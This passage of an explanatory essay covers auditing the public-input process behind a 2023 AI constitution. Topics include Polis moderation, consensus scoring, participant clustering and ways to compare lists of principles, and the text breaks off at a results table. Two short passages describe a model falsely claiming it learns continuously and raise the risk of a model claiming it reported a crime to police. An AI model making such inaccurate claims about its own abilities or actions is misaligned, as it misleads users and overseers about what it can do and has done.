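Suppose 100 people vote on four statements, and the software always forms two opinion groups. The first statement says an AI system should put the common good above individual preferences, and people split evenly on it. Most people agree with each of the other three, which say the system should discuss religion, present all sides of moral questions and give brief answers. The people who disagree with each of these three come equally from both sides of the common-good question.

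| Statement | Agree | Who disagrees | GAC with all four statements | GAC without the common-good statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | 50 | 50 people | 0.02 | Removed |
| Discuss religion | 80 | 20 people | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Present all sides | 90 | 10 of the 20 who disagree about religion | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Be brief | 86 | 14 of the 80 who agree about religion | 0.72 | 0.78 |

With all four columns in the vote table, the common-good votes vary the most, so they define the main direction of the map. The software splits people into two groups of 50, one for each side. In each group, 45 members want the AI to present all sides, so that statement scores 46/52 × 46/52 = 0.78. The statement about brevity has 43 supporters in each group and scores 0.716. Under the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, the first statement becomes a rule and the second falls just short.

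The auditor now deletes the common-good column. The largest remaining difference is over religion, so the map rotates and the software forms groups of 80 and 20. Everyone in the larger group wants all sides presented, but only half of the smaller group does, so that statement's score falls to 81/82 × 11/22 = 0.49. The brevity statement's score rises to 67/82 × 21/22 = 0.78. The two statements have swapped ranks, although nobody changed a vote and the deleted statement had no chance of winning.

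Deleting a winning statement can change only which statement takes its place. If the list has one place and the auditor deletes the winning statement about presenting all sides, the statement about brevity replaces it, but the groups and the other scores stay the same. An auditor should therefore count only changes beyond this replacement, and delete losing statements as well as winning ones.

The example exaggerates the effect of a single column, because the common-good votes make up 40 per cent of the variation in the table. One column among 275 would usually matter far less. But leaving out one statement at a time can also miss a real dependence on the menu. If the menu had two statements about the common good and people voted the same way on both, deleting either one would leave the groups unchanged, while deleting both would produce the swap, so the auditor should also try leaving out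 all the statements on a subject together.

These tests are quick to run. raykyri's *Polis Analysis & Simulation*, a version of the Polis calculations that runs in a web browser, analyzes a typical conversation in 0.3 to 1 second. At that speed, rerunning the analysis with each of the 275 statements from 2023 deleted in turn would take less than five minutes.

The auditor should first recompute the result with every statement included and use that as the baseline. A Polis data file lists the group the software assigned to each participant, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, but those groups partly depend on earlier stages of the conversation. An auditor who compared them with groups computed after deleting a statement could mistake a difference in method for the effect of the deletion.

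### How much moderators reject

Polis organisers choose between strict moderation, where participants see a statement only after a moderator accepts it, and permissive moderation, where they see it immediately and a moderator can remove it later. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, a guide for organisers, describes strict moderation as the default. Gelauff found it in 59 of the 115 conversations where he could tell which scheme applied. Polis does not notify people when a moderator rejects their statement, so they are unlikely to complain.

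Gelauff separates conversations by the share of available statements that participants voted on. The median participant voted on 93 per cent in the conversations he calls exhaustible and 15 per cent in open-ended ones.

| Participants' statements | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements submitted | 5,418 | 31,948 |
| Rejected, all statements pooled | 48.3% | 44.8% |
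| Rejected, median conversation | 14.0% | 30.1% |

Moderators rejected nearly half of all submissions, but a much smaller share in the median conversation. The pooled figure is higher because moderators tended to reject a larger share of statements in conversations with many submissions. The median is a better guide to what a typical organiser does, while the pooled figure better reflects what happens to a typical statement.

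Moderators neither accepted nor rejected another 6,240 statements, and under strict moderation nobody sees those either. They approved only 38 per cent of submissions across both kinds of conversation.

In 2023 the moderators removed about three-quarters of what people submitted, far more than either median. That alone doesn't show that they were too strict, because they were deleting duplicates, and a thousand people writing about the same chatbot will repeat one another.

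Some rejected ideas also come back in other words. Organisers on Polis can't edit a statement, so to correct one they have to reject it and submit a new version as a seed. Gelauff looked for participants' statements that nearly duplicated the seeds organisers added during a conversation. He found matches among earlier statements for 9.8 per cent of these seeds, and among later ones for 0.2 per cent. Some matches may be coincidence, but the difference suggests that organisers reword participants' statements. Before restoring a statement, an auditor should check whether the menu already contains a reworded version.

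### What an auditor can restore

When a moderator rejects a statement that already has votes, Polis sets the statement's column to zero, which removes its influence on the map. The votes stay in the exported files. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. Polis had entered 11 per cent of these automatically, because it records every author as agreeing with their own statement. Participants cast the other votes, about 161,000.

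These votes give some idea of what moderators remove. Gelauff took the 1,212 rejected statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, and compared them with statements from the same conversation that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 14.1). Most of the gap came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher, which could be due to chance.

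This pattern is more consistent with moderators removing unclear or irrelevant statements than with them suppressing unpopular opinions. But it is an average, so a biased moderator could also produce it by deleting a few popular statements along with many confusing ones. The 1,212 statements are also a small and unusual part of the nearly 17,000 that moderators rejected, because each stayed visible long enough to collect ten votes.

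Passes count against a statement, so most rejected statements would probably have scored worse than the ones that stayed. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in each of two groups scores 0.72, almost exactly the 2023 cut-off. With 9.3 points less agreement in both groups, it would score 0.57. But some rejected statements will have done much better than the average, and an audit has to find them.

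How to restore a statement depends on how many votes it has:

- **Many votes.** The auditor puts the column back and recomputes the result. All the votes come from people who took part before the removal, who may differ from those who came later.
- **A few votes.** The score says little, because Polis starts every estimate at one half. Even a statement with four votes in each of two groups, all in agreement, misses the 2023 cut-off.
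- **No votes except the author's.** The automatic vote gives a score of 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.33, which is no evidence of public support. Only the text is useful, and the auditor has to collect new votes on it.

The auditor should delete the automatic votes in every case, since the statement authors never cast them and may not agree with them. Where there was enough data, Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their view of their own statement, and in 18.5 per cent of these cases the prediction was disagreement. Some people may have submitted a statement just to see how others would vote.

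The exports don't include moderation times. If people voted on a removed statement, the moderator must have removed it after the last vote, possibly much later, so an auditor can't be sure who had a chance to see it. An auditor also can't tell from the stored votes how restoring the statement would have changed the votes on other statements or what people wrote.

To undo a single moderation rule, the auditor also needs to know why each statement was rejected. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses published Polis data, and the statement files it describes have columns for submission time, author, votes, moderation status and text, but not for the reason a statement was rejected. Two people would have to independently assign a reason to each rejected statement, and the auditor could then restore the statements that both assigned to the rule being undone.

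A rule that some careful organisers use and others don't is a good candidate for an audit. The Computational Democracy Project advises rejecting spam, duplicates and statements with more than one idea. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* adds a ban on factual claims that people can't easily verify. In a vote on chatbot rules, that ban might exclude "AI systems already favour one political party, so they should not discuss elections." One organiser could reasonably reject this as an unproven claim, while another could keep it as an opinion about elections.

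### The statement about reporting crime

The 2023 moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Huang and colleagues class the statement as irrelevant, but a critic could say the moderators removed a political opinion.

The case for feasibility begins with the grader, which only compares written responses. A written response cannot report a crime, so the principle could only reward responses that mention reporting one, and the model might learn to claim that it had alerted the police.

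Another principle on the public's list, "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement," led to a similar result. When the team asked the model trained on that list whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's own list said that it could not learn or improve over time. This is one exchange, but it shows why a developer might keep impossible instructions out of a constitution.

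The moderators also didn't exclude the subject of crime. The final list includes instructions for the model to be as law-abiding as possible and to refuse advice on unlawful acts. The moderators applied the same test to an apparently apolitical statement that the AI should be up to date with current events.

Obeying the law is different from reporting other people. Someone may want a chatbot to refuse to help with a burglary but not want it to inform on its users. The two principles about law therefore don't show what people think about reporting, which involves a tradeoff between users' privacy and other people's safety.

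The moderators were not entirely consistent either. They accepted the statement about learning from mistakes, although changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. They could also have reworded the statement about reporting, as they did with other statements. "The AI should encourage users to report serious crimes" would only require the model to produce text. The technical objection also no longer applies to many newer systems, because they can report things by sending emails or operating other software.

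Even if the technical objection was a good reason to keep the original wording out of the training text, the team could have let people vote on that wording, marked as applying to future systems, since people can have a view about what an AI should do before it is able to do it.

Whether the removal mattered depends on how people would have voted. An auditor could ask separate random samples of people to vote on three versions: the original, one that begins "If it becomes able to", and the one about encouraging users. If all three score well below the cut-off, the moderators' decision made no difference to the list. If only the version about encouraging users passes, the public lost a rule that the model could have followed because the moderators rejected the original instead of rewording it. If the other two pass as well, the public also wanted something that the developer would have had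 to consider for later systems.

Another rejected statement, which Huang and colleagues quoted when announcing the experiment, would deny AI to people with a criminal record and also have developers limit illegal uses of it. An auditor should instead split this statement and submit the parts separately, as the Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to do in such cases, because a vote on the whole would not show which half people supported. The half about illegal uses is close to a principle that won. The half about criminal records would limit who can use the product, which a company could do but a constitution could not.

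### Replacing the moderator

To find out how much the decisions depend on the moderator, the auditor gives the original submissions and the written criteria to several new moderators, who work separately. They should also get a description of what the model can do, since the 2023 decisions relied on it. If nine out of ten reject the statement about reporting crime, its removal follows from the criteria, and a critic should dispute the criteria. If they split five to five, the removal depended on who was moderating. Asking the same people to repeat some of their decisions a month later would show how much one person's judgement varies.

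A language model is a cheap alternative to human moderators. Bhatia and Sukthankar tested Mixtral, an openly available model, on the New Zealand data and on a conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They tried eight sets of instructions and compared the model's decisions with the moderators'. The simplest instructions, which asked it to accept, reject or say it was unsure, worked best. Asking it to reason first did not reliably help, and giving it seven detailed categories made it much worse.

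The best version of the model had an average F1 score of only 0.24, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of the model's rejections that were correct with the share of human rejections that it found. The model also rejected 6 per cent of the statements that humans had accepted (the false positive rate).

In Bowling Green, the model's false positive rate was again 6 per cent, but it missed most of the statements that humans rejected. Humans rejected 289 statements and accepted 607. The model's F1 score of 0.26, combined with its false positive rate, implies that it rejected roughly 49 of the 289 and 36 of the 607. It would have left about 811 statements on the menu, a third more than the humans did.

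This was partly because the model judged each statement separately, so it couldn't tell which were duplicates. Bhatia and Sukthankar explain that a long list of statements often exceeded the model's memory or the amount of text it could read at once. Current models can read several hundred short statements together and may do much better. Bhatia and Sukthankar conclude that the model could assist human moderators but not replace them.

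The scores also treat the human decisions as correct, and the study had no second set to compare them with. If two people with the same guidelines would have disagreed about a third of the statements, no model could match both. A model can also be inconsistent. Bhatia and Sukthankar cite research by Kolla and colleagues on Reddit moderation, in which GPT-3.5 sometimes reversed its decision when the researchers questioned it again. An auditor who uses a model should run it several times on the same submissions.

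For an audit, how often moderators disagree matters less than whether their disagreements change the result. Two moderators could disagree about 200 statements and still produce the same rules if those statements all score far below the cut-off, but disagreeing about only three would change the rules if all three would have won. The auditor should therefore collect votes on the disputed statements before deciding whether the choice of moderator matters.

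### Spam and abuse

An organiser might call it unfair to judge a process by restoring statements that no sensible person would have kept. The Computational Democracy Project's examples of spam include a random string of letters and "lol whatever". Participants can vote on only so many statements, and spam wastes their time. If the 2023 moderators had let in all 1,127 submissions, the same number of votes would have averaged about 34 per statement instead of as many as 139. Abuse could also upset participants or drive them away.

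No reasonable organiser would show people hate speech or random letters, so a sensitivity audit has no reason to restore them. The auditor should restore statements that independent moderators disagree about, and statements rejected under a rule that other careful organisers don't use. To keep clutter from affecting the comparison, the auditor should restore a few dozen at a time and give the comparison group an equally long list of statements.

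But an auditor shouldn't just take the moderators' word that a statement was spam or abuse. A badly spelled or angry statement can still contain a serious proposal or a view that many people hold. Someone outside the original team could read a random sample of these rejections without showing them to any voters. Suppose the moderators rejected 400 statements this way, and the reader finds no real proposal in a sample of 100. If 12 of the 400 had contained one, the chance of the sample missing all 12 would have been less than 5 per cent, so there are probably fewer than 12. If the reader does find a proposal inside an insult, the auditor can remove the insult and put the proposal to a vote.

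## Regrouping the participants

Removing or restoring a statement can change how the software groups participants, which can change the scores of other statements. An auditor can also test the grouping by itself, keeping every statement and vote but dividing the participants differently.

### How Polis arrives at its groups

Polis repeats its calculation throughout the vote, as new votes come in. In each round it fills the gaps in the vote table and uses principal components analysis to place the participants on a flat map, as described earlier. Small and colleagues explain how it then forms the groups:

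1. K-means clustering sorts the positions on the map into 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data needed to redraw it.
2. K-means then combines the small clusters into two, three, four and five groups, and Polis picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient.
3. Polis changes the number it reports only after the same new number has come out best four times in a row.

The silhouette coefficient measures how well separated the groups are. For each participant, a is the average distance to the other members of their group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The participant's score is b − a, divided by the larger of the two, so someone with an a of 1 and a b of 4 scores 0.75. The coefficient is the average score across all participants.

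Every round after the first starts from the directions, group centres and number of groups that the previous round produced. This saves computing time, but k-means can give different groups depending on where its centres start. The final groups can therefore depend on the order in which people voted as well as how they voted.

People who cast few votes land near the centre of the map, because averages fill most of their row. To offset this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C ÷ Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of the 275 statements in 2023, the factor would be 2.7. But Small and colleagues reported a bug that made Polis count rejected statements as if the person had voted on them. Adding about 850 rejected statements to both C and Cp would reduce the factor to 1.1. The researchers planned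 to fix this, so an auditor should check which version of the software processed the votes.

Polis also always produces at least two groups, even if the public has no real division. An auditor can test whether the division is real by shuffling the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it. Shuffling keeps each statement's popularity but breaks any link between a person's votes on different statements. If the shuffled votes produce groups about as well separated as the reported ones, the division is probably not real.

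### Recomputing the reported groups

Gelauff tested how much the inherited starting point matters by recomputing the number of groups in 112 conversations from their final votes, without the earlier rounds. He kept the same range of two to five groups. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9.

| Number of groups | Share of conversations, as reported | Share of conversations, recomputed |
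|---|---|---|
| Two | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| Three | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| Four | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Five | 2.6% | 10.7% |

One possible reason for the rise is that a conversation starts with two groups and the four-in-a-row rule delays any change, but Gelauff did not test this. He cautions that the recomputed numbers are no more correct than the reported ones and are "simply different". A better silhouette coefficient means only that the groups are further apart on a two-dimensional map, which is partly based on filled-in votes.

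He also could not reproduce the participant groups, because the exported files leave out the earlier rounds and when they ran. An auditor can use the exported groups to check the arithmetic of the consensus scores, but cannot verify the groups themselves.

This problem is separate from the random numbers that Polis uses to start its first round. Gelauff tried six random starts in each of 180 conversations, and the grouping was identical in 97.8 per cent of cases. Two auditors who recompute the groups from the same final votes should therefore get the same groups, but these may differ from the ones Polis reported.

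Two defensible methods give different numbers of groups for 42 of the 112 conversations. Gelauff did not recompute consensus scores, so his figures don't show how often the winning statements would also change.

### How the number of groups changes the score

Because group-aware consensus (GAC) is a product, each additional group usually lowers it, even when support is the same in every group. The table shows this for a statement with 87 per cent agreement, and its last column gives the agreement a statement needs in every group to reach the 2023 cut-off of 0.723.

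| Number of groups | GAC with 87% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.757 | 85.0% |
| Three | 0.659 | 89.8% |
| Four | 0.573 | 92.2% |
| Five | 0.498 | 93.7% |

The statement passes with two groups and fails with three.

Regrouping would have had a weaker effect in 2023, because Huang and colleagues fixed the number of ideas rather than a minimum score. If Polis had reported three groups, nearly all the scores would have fallen, and the list would have ended at a lower score. If support for each statement had been the same in every group, the statements would have kept their order and the list would not have changed.

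The order changes when splitting a group reveals a disagreement within it. Suppose 86 per cent of every group supports statement A, while statement B has 95 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other. With two groups, B leads by 0.76 to 0.74. Then the software splits the second group into equal halves, and support for B is 95 per cent in one half and 65 per cent in the other. B's score falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.59 and A's to 0.64, so A now gets the place if only one is left on the list.

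That change is justified if the people in the new group share an outlook, but not if they are together only because of where k-means placed the boundary between clusters.

### Testing whether the groups are stable

An auditor can start by sorting participants into two, three, four and five groups in turn, and then change the grouping method. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a Polis documentation page, says there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It describes k-means as an old, simple method that finds only a limited range of patterns but is easy to interpret.

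Grossi (2026) makes more specific criticisms in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Filling gaps with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal components analysis was not designed for data with only two values, such as approve or disapprove. K-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their position. Researchers have developed fairer clustering methods, but Grossi considers choosing a method that represents participants fairly an open problem.

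Trying several methods on the same data shows whether this matters in practice. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) applied three algorithms that treat people as a network and look for closely connected sets. Their results were consistent with those of hierarchical clustering, a common method that builds groups step by step, starting with the most similar people. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison used a refined set of survey questions, whereas most cells in a Polis table are empty.

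The test can also vary how votes are coded. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that many grouping methods are sensitive to how the variables are scaled. Before grouping people in a survey, it moved the middle answer on 12 five-point questions further from the answers on either side. It then standardised all the questions so that each had the same influence. Polis does not standardise, so a statement that divides people evenly has about five times the variance of one with 95 per cent agreement. Standardising would give both statements the same influence on the map, and so give more weight to the few people who reject the near-unanimous one.

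The auditor can test how much the groups depend on who took part by bootstrapping the participants, as described for the grid of 144 versions, and regrouping each new sample. Each sample contains about 63 per cent of the original participants. The auditor compares these participants' new groups with their original ones.

### Comparing two groupings

The labels of the groups are arbitrary, so an auditor can't simply count how many people stayed in Group A. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of participants. Let N be the number of possible pairs, F the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, S the number that the second puts together, and T the number that both put together. Then:

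expected overlap = F × S ÷ N

adjusted Rand index = (T − expected overlap) ÷ ((F + S) ÷ 2 − expected overlap)

The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and averages 0 when they match only by chance.

Suppose the first grouping of six people is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second is {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are 15 possible pairs. The first grouping puts 6 of them together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. The expected overlap is 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8, and the index is (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The two groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs (67 per cent) the same way, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

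A low index can mean that people have changed sides or that one group has split. For example, the two groups in 2023 originally had 708 and 386 members. If the software cut the larger group in half, the index would be only 0.59, even though nobody had joined people from the other group. The auditor should therefore first compare groupings with the same number of groups, and report splits separately.

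### Unstable groups and unstable rules

The groups can be unstable while the list of rules stays the same. Suppose everyone votes, 87 per cent agree with a statement, and the software forms two groups of equal size. The GAC is lowest if everyone who doesn't agree is in the same group, where agreement is then 74 per cent. That gives a GAC of 1 × 0.74 = 0.74, which is above the 2023 cut-off, so the statement would pass however the software divided people into halves.

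When the groups are unequal, a statement needs more overall support for the same guarantee, because the people who don't agree can make up a larger share of the smaller group. If the smaller group has 35 per cent of the participants, as in 2023, a statement needs just over 90 per cent agreement overall to pass under every possible division. An auditor can use this calculation to find statements whose place doesn't depend on the grouping, but should allow a margin for incomplete votes.

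Conversely, the list can change when the groups hardly do. Suppose two groups have 50 members each, and 46 people in the first and 41 in the second agree with a statement. With the usual adjustment for small numbers, the statement's GAC is 47/52 × 42/52 = 0.730. If four supporters move from the second group to the first, the score falls to 51/56 × 38/48 = 0.721 and the statement misses the cut-off, even though the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is 0.84.

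For a developer choosing rules, each rule's inclusion frequency across the regroupings therefore matters more than the index, which is more useful for judging claims about the groups themselves. If the index is low, the claim that a rule unites two camps isn't well supported, even if the rule is included in every regrouping, because the camps may not exist.

### Scores that rely less on clusters

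An organiser could instead use a score that depends less on the grouping, but each alternative gives something up.

The simplest change is to take the geometric mean of the groups' agreement rates, which is the square root of the GAC for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. A statement with 87 per cent agreement in every group then scores 0.87 however many groups there are, so a fixed cut-off always represents the same average level of agreement. But for any given grouping the geometric mean ranks statements exactly as the GAC does, so statement B would still lead A by 0.87 to 0.86 with two groups and trail it by 0.84 to 0.86 with three.

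Weighting the geometric mean by group size would make it less sensitive to small groups, but would also remove most of their protection. Suppose a statement has 95 per cent support in a group with 95 per cent of the participants, and 20 per cent support in the only other group. Its GAC is 0.19, but the weighted score is 0.88.

Another option is to score each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. Konya and colleagues used this minimum to find points of consensus. The minimum also stays at 0.87 in the example, and it is easy to explain. However, it does not reflect how much support the statement has in the other groups, and one small group with few votes can determine the score.

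The minimum and the product can also rank the same two patterns of support in opposite orders. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give an example with groups of 70 and 30 per cent and a statement that 60 per cent of all participants approve. If approval is 60 per cent in both groups, the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43 per cent of the larger one does, the minimum falls and the product rises, both to 0.43. For a given level of overall approval, the product is highest when each group supplies the same number of supporters, even if the groups differ in size. Someone who thinks a rule should favour equal rates of support will find this odd.

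Konya and colleagues also avoided clustering, by comparing groups defined by demographics such as age, religion and political party. Support for their final policy guidelines was at least 70 to 75 per cent in every group. Adding a statement doesn't change these groups, and anyone with the data can reproduce them. But the method misses divisions that cut across demographic lines, such as one between people who trust chatbots and people who don't. Somebody also has to choose the categories, and the more they include, the lower the minimum support across groups will tend to be by chance. If 20 separate groups of 40 people all had a true agreement rate of 85 per cent, the lowest observed rate would typically be around 74 per cent.

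The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* suggests that organisers could define groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. This would capture differences of opinion directly, but whoever picks the statements would have a great deal of influence over which rules win.

Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the participants. To score a statement, they split the participants by whether they approve each other statement on the menu, measure how well the statement being scored bridges each split, and average the results. One version, called pairwise disagreement, gives a statement a high score if many pairs of its supporters disagree about other things. In tests on French election data and Polis votes, they found their scores much more robust to missing votes than the GAC.

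This averaging also limits how much one extra statement can change the scores. With 275 statements on the menu, adding another can change any existing score by at most 1/276, or about 0.004, if people's votes stay the same. Under the GAC, one added statement can change all the groups. A weakness of averaging is that paraphrasing a statement gives its subject more weight. Suppose a rule scores 0.80 across a divide over religion and 0.50 across a divide over privacy. With one statement on each subject, its average is 0.65. If the organisers add two paraphrases of the privacy statement, the average falls to 0.575. An average can also hide strong opposition from one small group, which the GAC would reveal if the software found that group.

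Another approach guarantees something to every possible coalition, so nobody has to decide which groups exist. Grossi describes a rule of proportionality for choosing a list. If a tenth of the participants agree on two ideas and the list has 20 places, at least two should go to ideas they support. One way to pursue this is harmonic scoring, in which each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first idea on it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

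Suppose 70 of 100 people support ideas A, B and C, and the other 30 support only D. A list of A, B and C scores 70 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 128. Replacing C with D gives 70 × (1 + 1/2) + 30 × 1 = 135, so D gets a place. The minority is represented, but by an idea that 70 per cent of people don't support and that may contradict A or B. The proportional veto core instead protects coalitions by letting them block statements, but applying it requires people's preferences between statements, which agree-or-disagree votes only partly reveal.

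Proportional lists therefore suit an earlier stage better than the final choice of rules for a single model. An organiser could use one to cut several hundred statements to a shortlist of a few dozen that includes something every sizeable coalition supports. Everyone could then vote on the whole shortlist, so the software would have no missing votes to fill in when it forms the groups.

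## Measuring how similar two sets of principles are

Most audit tests end with two lists of principles, one from the original process and one from an altered version, and the auditor has to say how different they are. Without a fixed way of counting, two analysts could disagree about whether the lists are mostly the same or mostly different. The auditor also needs to use the same measure throughout the audit to tell whether a new moderation rule changed the list more than a new cut-off did, or more than chance would.

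### Counting shared ideas

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = ideas on both lists ÷ ideas on at least one list

Suppose two versions of the 2023 process each produce 95 ideas and have 70 in common. Each list also has 25 ideas of its own, for a total of 120 different ideas. The Jaccard index is therefore 70/120 = 0.58, while the overlap as a share of either list is 70/95 = 0.74. Developers can use the share to see how much of their list survived the change. The index is lower because its total includes both the ideas that left and the ideas that replaced them. Auditors should publish the size of each list and the number of shared ideas so that readers can calculate either figure.

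Neither figure accounts for how many ideas were competing. If 275 ideas compete for 95 places, two lists drawn at random share 95 × 95 ÷ 275 = 33 ideas on average, so an overlap of 70 is far more than chance would produce. But if only 120 ideas compete, any two lists of 95 must share at least 70, because each list leaves out only 25 ideas. The auditor can correct for this as the adjusted Rand index does for groupings of people, by subtracting the expected overlap from the actual overlap and dividing by the largest value that difference could take. With 275 competing ideas, the corrected score is (70 − 33) ÷ (95 − 33) = 0.60. With 120, it is −0.26, which is worse than chance.

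All of these calculations depend on someone first deciding which ideas the lists share. This is easy when both lists come from the same set of stored statements, but much harder when different people wrote the lists.

### Matching by text embeddings

Software can match principles by converting each one to an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair across the two lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The software then matches each principle with at most one on the other list, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and counts matches above a threshold as shared principles.

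The one-to-one limit stops a vague principle, such as the public list's "Choose the response that is most acceptable", from matching a dozen others. But it can also undercount overlap. One of Anthropic's principles is to choose the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response. The public list covers these ideas in separate principles, and only one of those can be matched to it.

A bigger problem is that embeddings can give opposite instructions a high similarity. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a system meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. One instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." After "withhold" was changed to "administer", the two versions still had a similarity of 0.96, far above the system's threshold of 0.60. The system missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including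 some that weakened "must" to "should". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences even raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

Embeddings carry some information about negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), nine models placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77 per cent of cases, across all the sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar. But in one example, about polar bears and obesity, eight of the models rated the sentence as closer to its negation, and the ninth scored the two equally. Frias found that the two strongest of nine setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time when both shared the same number of words with the original. His figures are rough because his test sets had only ten pairs of each kind.

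An auditor can test a matching method by having a writer make two copies of one list, one that rewords every principle without changing its meaning and one that reverses every principle by changing a word or two. The reworded copy should score close to 1 against the original, and the reversed copy close to 0. The writer should be someone who did not set up the method. Frias tried to repair the embedding test by also counting shared words. The revised test was right 75 per cent of the time on an earlier set of texts from his own project, but only 53 per cent of the time on texts from a separate writing session, where guessing would score 50.

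A method that fails on the reversed copy can still save work by suggesting the five most likely matches for each principle. People can then decide whether any of them states the same rule.

### Human coders

Huang and colleagues compared the public's principles with Anthropic's by hand. Working independently, they summarized each principle in one or two words, such as "objectivity", and looked for overlaps. They then settled the borderline cases together. For example, the public's list has a rule against sexual harassment. Anthropic's list has no separate rule on it, but includes a principle favoring the response that is least "insulting, harassing, or hateful". The team counted this as a marginal overlap.

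They concluded that the ideas in the two lists overlapped by roughly 50 per cent, without saying what this was a percentage of. Each list contained 95 distinct ideas. If half the ideas on each list were shared, that would be about 48 ideas and a Jaccard index of 0.33. If 50 per cent was the Jaccard index, the lists would share about 63 ideas.

The result also depends on how broad the labels are and whether a clause can have more than one. With the label "harm", a rule against encouraging self-harm matches a rule against insults, but with more specific labels it doesn't. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models from six families draft 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents, then sorted the 627 clauses into 11 themes and 50 narrower categories. All 40 constitutions prohibited "digital slavery", but only 12 clauses were in that category,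 because each clause could have only one label and most of those mentioning slavery had another. Comparing the constitutions by these labels would therefore have missed a rule that they all shared.

Counting shared themes can also make sets of principles look more alike than they are. About six of the themes appeared in all or most of the constitutions, but one model family devoted 50 per cent of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and another only 12 per cent. If a developer draws principles from a list at random during training, as in Constitutional AI, this difference affects how often the grader applies each idea.

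An auditor should have at least two people match the lists separately and should report how far they agree on the matches. The usual percentage of identical decisions is misleading here. With 75 principles on one list and 58 on the other, there are 4,350 possible pairs, and nearly all are obvious mismatches. If two people each mark 40 matches and agree on 30, they make the same decision on 99.5 per cent of all pairs but agree on only 30 of the 50 that either of them marked.

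Counting matches works less well when the documents differ in form. *Living constitutions* (2026) instead uses structured close reading to compare Anthropic's 2023 constitution with its 2026 successor, and sets out the newer document's hierarchy of values. A count of shared values would not show whether two documents rank those values differently.

### Entailment

Coders usually decide only whether two principles match. An entailment test is more precise because coders check whether a response could satisfy the first principle while breaking the second, and vice versa. If neither is possible, the principles are equivalent. If only one is possible, one principle is stricter than the other.

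For example, both 2023 lists have a principle about torture, slavery and cruelty. The public's principle favours the response that "least endorses" them, while Anthropic's favours the one that most "discourages and opposes" them. A response that changes the subject satisfies only the public's principle, because it neither endorses nor opposes torture. A response that firmly opposes torture satisfies both, so Anthropic's principle is stricter, although a coder would probably give both principles the same label.

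Testing 4,350 pairs in both directions takes 8,700 judgements, so an auditor would want a language model to do most of them. The evidence on how reliable this would be is mixed. A small model built for entailment did no better than chance on Frias's separately written texts. Current general-purpose models may do much better, but they interpret rules differently from one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and the Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

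Judging a response against a rule is a different task from comparing two rules, so these figures are only a warning. An auditor could use several models, accept the verdicts they all agree on, and have people judge the rest. The auditor should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since the models can all make the same mistake.

### Giving more weight to the top of the list

The measures so far treat a principle that barely passed the cut-off the same as the most popular one. A rank-weighted measure gives more weight to the top of each list. One simple version, average overlap, calculates the share of principles that the two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three, and so on, then averages those shares.

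Suppose two ranked lists of four ideas have three in common, in the same order. If the lists differ only in last place, the shares of ideas in common among the top one, two, three and four are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.94. If they differ only in first place, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average is 0.48. The Jaccard index is 0.60 in both cases.

A rank-weighted measure is useful when rank affects what the developer does, for example if the training gave more weight to principles with higher consensus scores. Huang and colleagues considered that option but did not use it. Once a statement was on their list, its rank no longer mattered, so a rank-weighted measure could show large differences that would have had no effect on the model. Small gaps between scores can also be due to chance, and the measure would then give heavy weight to a random change of order near the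 top.

### What the two constitutions did to the models

The 2023 experiment also compared how models behaved after training on each list. Training differed only in the constitution used. Both models had the same training data, settings and random seeds, which are the starting values for the random choices made in training.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
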